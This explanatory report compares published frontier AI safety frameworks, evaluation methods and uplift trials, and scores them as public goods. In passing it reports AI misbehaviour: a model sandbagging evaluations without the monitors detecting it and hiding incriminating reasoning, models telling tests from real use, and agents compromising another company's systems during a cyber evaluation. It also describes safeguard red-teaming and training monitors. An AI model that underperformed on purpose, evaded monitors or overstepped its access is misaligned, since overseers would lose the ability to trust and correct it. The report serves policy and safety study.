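# Frontier safety frameworks and published evaluation methods as shared public goods

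## The basic ideas: frameworks, evaluations and public goods

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and manage the catastrophic risks they pose, mainly weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and AI systems that act outside human control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published their own by the end of 2025. Some developers also publish the tests they base their decisions on. Anyone can read these documents and rivals can copy them, so the economic idea of a public good is relevant to them.

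### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larch is a frontier developer, meaning that it trains a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its framework contains a threat model, which describes one way an AI model could lead to severe harm. In Larch's threat model, a person with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience produces a known pathogen by following the AI model's coaching. The framework also contains a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which Larch must strengthen its protections. Larch sets this threshold at "substantial help" to such a person.

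Before release, Larch runs an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that informs a safety decision. Larch recruits sixty science graduates and randomly splits them into two groups of thirty. One group attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure with only a search engine. The other group also has the model, with its refusals switched off. Five people (17 per cent) in the search-engine group complete the stand-in, compared with fourteen (47 per cent) in the group with the model. The gap of 30 percentage points is the model's uplift, the extra success people have at a task with a model's help, compared with a baseline without it.

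Larch's staff judge that 30 points is substantial, so under the framework they may now release the model only with stronger safeguards. They add a filter that blocks answers on the subject, and they vet people who want to use the model for advanced biology. They also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filter.

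Measured uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework, which the evaluation nonprofit METR excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's newer model does not lower the figure. A developer could instead measure marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival already sells an equally helpful model, Larch's model has an uplift of 30 points over a search engine but perhaps no marginal risk.

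Real results are seldom as clear as Larch's. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The threshold for requiring these safeguards was that a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before, and Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger. It added classifiers, which are models that monitor inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. To protect the model's weights from theft, it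 also limited the flow of data out of its systems, among other defences.

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. In these cases, the developers acted because they could not show that their models were safely below a threshold, so their decisions depended heavily on the tests.

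### Four kinds of evaluation

The kind of evaluation that takes the fewest resources is a question set with a marking scheme, which testers can run on every new model to compare the results over time. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, found that successive language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Systems have since overtaken PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, as the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

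Agent tasks test what a model can do when it acts on its own in software, over many steps and with tools such as a web browser. An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on test tasks, records its actions and scores them. In an early demonstration prepared by METR and the institute, an agent had to steal a volunteer student's login details. It researched the student well and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an email account.

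Uplift trials, such as Larch's, measure how much a model helps people perform a task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a version in which a treatment group has a frontier model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt steps from a protocol for making a pathogen. These trials give the most direct evidence on whether a model helps novices, but they require volunteers, supervision and time that a question set does not.

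Adversarial testing of safeguards is a form of red-teaming in which testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters. When the AI Safety Institute did this in 2023 with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and the more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

A model may need testing both with and without its guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates tests of maximal capability, which testers run before adding guardrails, from tests of the guardrails themselves. The quality of a capability test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If Larch's volunteers had received a badly configured model, the trial might have found an uplift of 5 points, and the company would have released a dangerous system believing it was safe. Models have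 also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the reasons why reliable testing before release has become harder.

### Public goods and club goods

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Ocean fish stocks are non-excludable but rival, since anyone can fish them but each catch leaves fewer fish. Economists call an academic journal a club good because reading it uses nothing up, but the publisher can exclude anyone without a subscription.

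People who describe AI safety work as a public good may have any of four things in mind, and the properties differ.

| What developers might share | Non-rival? | Non-excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a framework | Yes | Yes, after publication |
| Method of an evaluation | The design is; secret test items lose value as they spread | Only if the owner publishes it |
| Results of an evaluation | Yes | Only for the results the owner publishes |
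| Safety of the whole industry | Yes | Yes |

The text fits the definition well. A company can copy its thresholds word for word from Anthropic's policy, and the document is still there for the next reader. Anthropic could have kept the policy private in 2023, but it cannot easily withdraw it now. METR's *Published company policies*, an online index, lists nine versions of the policy, from the original to v3.4, so readers can also see what Anthropic changed.

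A company that copies a published policy does not get the means to carry it out. A threshold for biological weapons is of little use to a company without biologists, tests and secure computers, and those remain private and expensive. Developers also withhold some of their reasoning. In its 2025 account of the Claude Opus 4 safeguards, Anthropic left out the details of its priority threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse.

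An evaluation method includes the tasks, the marking scheme, the harness and the elicitation. As software, it is non-rival, since two developers can run the same code at once. But if the test questions and answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can score well from memory and its score becomes misleading. Wide circulation can therefore use up a test even though no single run does, so an owner who wants the test to last has a reason to exclude people. The AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Test items shared only among a few trusted developers and government testers are a club good.

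This applies to some methods much more than to others. The design of Larch's trial contains no answers for a model to memorise, so the trial still works if everyone knows that one group gets a search engine and the other gets the model as well. A developer can therefore often publish a design and hold back the items. A good method for elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability in a test, is more awkward to publish because an attacker could use it too. It seems a clear case of the tension that Blomquist and colleagues point to between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of risky capabilities.

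Developers usually report results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models. A finding is non-rival, but whoever ran the test decides who sees it and in how much detail. The AI Safety Institute planned to publish only some of its results, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that evaluation reports are hard to interpret because they omit details.

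Results are also less reusable than methods. A competitor can learn from Larch's 30-point result that a model of this strength can help novices, which is a useful warning. But it needs the test to find out how its own model would do.

The safety of the whole industry is an outcome, so no company can publish it as it would a document. If no developer's model ever helps anyone start a pandemic, everybody benefits, including a developer that spent nothing on safeguards. That developer is free riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety because of free riding.

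Blomquist and colleagues' framing of AI safety as a global public good covers knowledge, measures and practices as well as protection from harm. But a framework that everyone can read and nobody follows would meet both parts of the definition of a public good without protecting anyone. Publication makes the industry safer only if it changes what developers do, whether because the publisher follows its own framework, a rival adopts it, or a regulator enforces it.

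### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, credited METR (then ARC Evals) with the approach that inspired it, and hoped it would give "useful inspiration" to other companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, over half of them from that year. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025). A similar duty begins in New York on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. In November 2026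 the Governor of California released recommendations that the state go beyond requiring publication and set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The spread from one document to twelve could reflect a great deal of sharing or very little. Which it is depends on what developers share, whether other developers use it, and why a company would give its rivals something it paid to make.

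## What the published frameworks contain

The twelve published frameworks broadly follow the same steps as Larch's: a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation and then safeguards. Most companies also state when they would stop work, who checks their decisions and how they will revise the framework.

METR compared the twelve texts in December 2025 by looking for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
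|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
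| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. Amazon lacked only the conditions for halting development. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, had four.

METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, not how strong the element was. For accountability and elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability in tests, it counted a stated intention as enough. Elicitation is the least common element, although the thresholds depend on it. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, both set thresholds and rely more than most on benchmark scores, but METR found no commitment to elicitation from either.

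### From threat model to decision

A company's threat models determine what it tests for. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Six name the automation of AI research, which could greatly speed up AI development. Meta and G42 list only weapons and cyberattacks, so neither list would give a company that copied it a reason to test whether its model could replace AI researchers. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but no weapons of mass destruction.

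Google DeepMind turns a threat model into a capability threshold by tracing the main paths through which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete each path. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI sets two levels in each risk area. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too.

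GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company rated Critical, because of its skill in cyberattacks. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that material from the test had leaked into Astra's training data, so they built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. The flaws were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6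 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a single file. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had reached the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, describes the company's routine tests as proxies, with performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score is a reason to look at stronger evidence, such as expert red-teaming and expensive outside evaluations. OpenAI makes the final determination by judging all the evidence together. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better tools or prompts may later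 get more out of the same model.

Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year of its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, as it recorded in its log of changes (Anthropic 2026). Testers had not always prompted the model to reason step by step, or given it several attempts and counted the best one. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that staff would not rush the elicitation. The longer interval may produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to improve between them.

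Once a model crosses a threshold, the company needs safeguards that match the threat. For Astra, OpenAI planned for both malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without authorisation. It trained Astra to refuse more firmly. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also added monitors that can stop the model if its reasoning or actions look unauthorised.

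To protect model weights, OpenAI's governance framework lists encryption, access approval by several people, detailed logs and staff screening. Anthropic published a longer list of planned controls in October 2024. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and security teams would sweep offices for hidden surveillance devices and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

The company then decides whether to continue. OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might be at Critical. It had also just dealt with an incident in which its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest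 planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. It released Astra six days later.

OpenAI itself decided when Astra's safeguards were good enough, and it accepted some known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning. When testers asked Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's case for release also rested on other results, including fewer attempts to break security restrictions.

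Oversight differs between companies mainly in who decides and who is only informed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They must then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps hold the company to its mission. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises on whether risks are acceptable.

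Every framework also includes a way to change it. OpenAI has committed to reassess its governance framework at least every twelve months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy, and the company publishes the new text and a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. Small edits can matter, as when Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

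### Five companies' thresholds for biological weapons

The frameworks are easiest to compare on a danger they all address. In the table, Anthropic's thresholds come from its July 2026 policy, and the other companies' thresholds come from the texts that METR excerpted in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company and level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
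|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
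| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or automate the whole production of a biological one | None |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | An expert with a PhD, or someone with medium skill | Develop a novel threat (the expert) or a known one (medium skill) | None |
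| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or someone with low skill | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat (the expert) or a known one (low skill) | None |
| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out the complex work behind known weapons of medium impact | Whatever the model "uniquely" enables |

Meta has two further outcomes for skilled groups, which cover high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents and high-impact weapons with new capabilities.

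The invented company Larch illustrates these differences. Its volunteers were science graduates, and its model raised their success rate from 17 to 47 per cent. Anthropic would count them as people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI would count them as novices. Microsoft gives an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of medium skill. If 30 points is a meaningful uplift, Larch's model would be High under both OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions. To reach Critical under Microsoft's definition, the model would have to give comparable help to someone less skilled, while under OpenAI's it would have to either help experts create something new or work without people.

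Google DeepMind classifies people by resources rather than skill. A trained virologist working alone on a small budget would be a low-resourced actor under its definition but an expert under Microsoft's. Companies testing the same model could therefore recruit quite different volunteers.

Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Like OpenAI's baseline, it stays fixed when rivals' models improve. Meta instead sets its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. On a plain reading, a model would no longer meet that condition once a competitor released an equally capable one, and its developer could then release it with weaker safeguards even though it was just as dangerous as before.

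A fixed baseline is hard to test against because nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021. Larch's control group used a present-day search engine, and many search engines now show AI-written answers. If the group saw such answers, the trial would understate the uplift over the tools of 2021. Larch could block those answers, but volunteers might still find web pages written with a model's help.

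The definitions also differ in how they describe harm. OpenAI's High level refers to known threats without stating how many people they could kill. Its governance framework, however, defines the risks it covers to include incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic's 2025 wording covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the thresholds in its 2026 policy cover only the first two. OpenAI still includes all four but puts biology first, arguing that key nuclear knowledge is classified and that materials and equipment are hard to get.

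Google DeepMind's definition is the hardest to apply because it concerns expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that ten groups try to make a pathogen over a decade, each has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each success would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths. If a model raises each group's chance to 3 per cent, the expected toll rises to 30,000, so the model adds 20,000. An uplift trial can help estimate only the change in the chance of success. The number of groups and the death toll must come from intelligence, history or guesswork, and an error in either changes the result as much as an error in the trial.

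None of the five companies states in these definitions how many percentage points of uplift count as "significant" or "meaningful". Meta's first outcome includes groups that can "consistently" carry out difficult laboratory procedures, and it is unclear whether 47 per cent would count as consistent. Two companies using identical wording could therefore reach opposite decisions from Larch's result.

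### Anthropic's plans, recommendations and reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. The central change is a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because it argues that the overall risk also depends on other developers.

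| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the safeguards it introduced for Claude Opus 4 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and give policymakers advice on the most worrying threats | The same kind of argument, but for well-resourced attackers |
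| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on models' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research in key fields | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, and start ambitious security research | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by top-tier states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

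The two columns are close for non-novel weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, but far apart for automated research. There, the industry recommendation would probably require security at about the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, plus controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic promises projects and monitoring, and expects to "lead the industry", but does not guarantee that its AI will be safe at that level. A competitor could copy the right-hand column as good practice, or the middle one as what a leading company finds achievable.

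Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually precise. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if two years of AI progress happen in one. The second criterion also requires that automation is a plausible main cause and that the trend looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years of progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the number of researchers, or their productivity, might produce much less progress than that.

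Most of the other thresholds are deliberately far vaguer. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It asks for arguments instead of fixed tests, which lets developers use better evidence as it appears. Anthropic acknowledges that two developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide.

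Anthropic makes its plans more concrete in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls these goals, not hard commitments, but says it will grade its progress openly and try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 Anthropic had announced that it had met two goals, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the research goal with more detailed goals for the work itself. Both achievements are steps towards protection, but they don't show how much safer the models became.

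The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all the models the company offers to the public and certain models it uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. The report must describe the threat models, test results and safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk for each threat. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any changes to the safeguards described in the previous report.

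Readers can compare one Anthropic report with the next. If a report describes a monitoring system and Anthropic later weakens it, the company must disclose the change if it is noteworthy, generally in a subsequent report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small because of rivals' models. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

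An earlier report shows why Anthropic moved in this direction. A written argument about overall risk is still useful when a test no longer gives a clear answer. In February 2026, under the previous version of its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its junior researchers. But it reported that such automation was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, although its policy did not require one below the threshold.

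Outside readers can check only part of these reports. Anthropic may remove details to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or preserve privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. It shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. An external review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the redactions would prevent an outside expert from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism without revealing confidential information.

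In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the think tank GovAI considers the Roadmap and Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That seems right for most reports, since Anthropic chooses the tests, runs many of them and writes the conclusions. The compulsory external reviews would help only once models are extremely capable.

### The other developers' current texts

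OpenAI has two frameworks that apply side by side. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its governance framework applies relevant parts of that policy to meet laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The governance framework repeats the policy's biological thresholds, but calls the High threshold "Tier 2" and the Critical threshold "Tier 3".

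The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which OpenAI's methods are less developed. OpenAI has no settled thresholds for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model does work broadly equal to that of a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement.

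OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework when it released Astra, but had announced in August that it would revise the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was then writing a framework to make this a rule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organised the company's safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. The Preparedness Framework's Critical level already required safeguards during development, but the newer approach would bring more of the company's training under formal review.

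METR's comparison covers the other large developers' frameworks as of December 2025. California law requires yearly reviews, so the wording may have changed since.

Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which had separate sets of Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Microsoft rated models low, medium, high or critical in CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. It chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility while the science was young. These thresholds are easy to adapt to new models, but they leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

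Meta committed to stopping development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Amazon committed to applying safeguards when a model crossed one of its Critical Capability Thresholds, which covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI set numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control, but said that it "may" use them. A number is easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", but it offers less assurance if the company is free not to apply it.

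### What another developer could copy

A new developer could take most of its framework from these documents. It could start with the common threat models, use Google DeepMind's method to derive a threshold from each one, and adopt OpenAI's rule that the most dangerous models need safeguards during development. It could also take Anthropic's definition of a doubled rate of progress, list of contents for a Risk Report, and rules on who may act as an external reviewer. None of this depends on secret technology, and the developer could have a usable draft in a few days.

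The tests would take much longer. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, but its governance framework does not list them, so a company that copied the wording of Tier 2 would have to decide for itself what score is worrying. The company could learn from the account of Astra that a benchmark of recent flaws is a sensible check on contamination, but it would need security experts to build one and to replace the flaws as newer models learned about them.

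OpenAI monitors its own models during training with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which alert the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Another developer could adopt these steps immediately, but it would still have to train its own classifiers, keep staff on call and provide the extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run.

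Security has a similar gap because Anthropic described its planned controls only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers. A rival can learn that access to the weights should require approval from more than one person, but not how Anthropic's systems enforce this or where they have failed. Redactions in a Risk Report can hide similar details from a rival's safety team, even when Anthropic's staff and reviewers can read them.

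Some promises also depend on institutions that barely exist. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for external review of Risk Reports, and described its approach as an experiment. A smaller developer that copied the promise of external review would have to find reviewers with expertise in dangerous capabilities, no financial stake in the company and enough independence to criticise it in public.

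## How specific the frameworks are: studies that score them

A developer can borrow from another company's framework only what is worded specifically. A rival can copy a rule to test models every three months, but it can't learn when to test from a promise to test "as appropriate". Several research groups have scored the frameworks or the companies behind them, and one also estimated how much a company could gain by copying its peers.

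### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, made the most detailed attempt to score the frameworks. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies 65 criteria to the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. The criteria come from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

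The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers decision-making and oversight.

For each criterion, a framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 meant that the text did not mention the subject, 25 that it covered part of it with few details, and 50 that it had a structured approach with important gaps. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". On how often a company tests its models, for example, Anthropic received 100 because it specified both a time interval and an amount of extra computing power that would trigger new tests, while seven companies received 10 or less. One researcher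 first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
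| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The six companies whose frameworks had all nine of METR's common elements scored between 18 and 34 per cent here, so a framework can contain every usual part and still lack detail. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

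Identification has the lowest median, but Stelling and colleagues consider analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension because even the best scores there are low. The main gap is risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Their example of a good tolerance is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No framework combines probability and severity in this way. OpenAI comes close on severity, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not give the probability it would accept.

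Numerical targets for safeguards are just as rare. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting them, such as a promise that attempts to get past a model's refusals will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve scored 0 on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

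### What copying could achieve

The bottom row of the table describes a hypothetical company that adopted the best wording from any framework on each of the 65 criteria. It would score 54 per cent, the average of its scores on the four dimensions (47, 39, 54 and 75). Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling. A company at the median could triple its score by adopting the same wording, and Anthropic could gain 20 points.

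The largest gains would be in governance, where the median company scores 20 per cent and the ceiling is 75 per cent. G42 has a risk committee of named officers and promises an annual external audit. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its board can reverse decisions by the company's leaders. Anthropic protects staff who report breaches. Other companies could adopt all of these measures without solving any scientific problem, but most have not.

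In analysis and evaluation, by contrast, copying would take a company only to 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance may be that companies haven't adopted existing methods, while in analysis the methods that would earn the remaining points may not exist yet.

The ceiling probably overstates what a leading developer could easily adopt. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). NVIDIA, for example, scored 75 per cent on escalation procedures, partly because it promises regular safety drills, yet METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework. It is easy for companies with less capable models to make ambitious promises if they do not expect to have to act on them soon. The ceiling also measures only the wording of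 commitments, not companies' means of carrying them out.

Even so, the gap between 18 and 54 per cent is large. Much better text than the typical company uses is already freely available, so a lack of examples cannot be the main reason most frameworks are vague.

### How much the scores depend on the yardstick

The ranking depends on the weights given to the four dimensions. If governance were left out, OpenAI would average 33 per cent and overtake Anthropic, at 29 per cent, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth, with 20 per cent. If treatment counted for half the total, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta. No company reached 50 per cent in any dimension, so no choice of weights could lift a company's total above 50 per cent. SaferAI's researchers disclose that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

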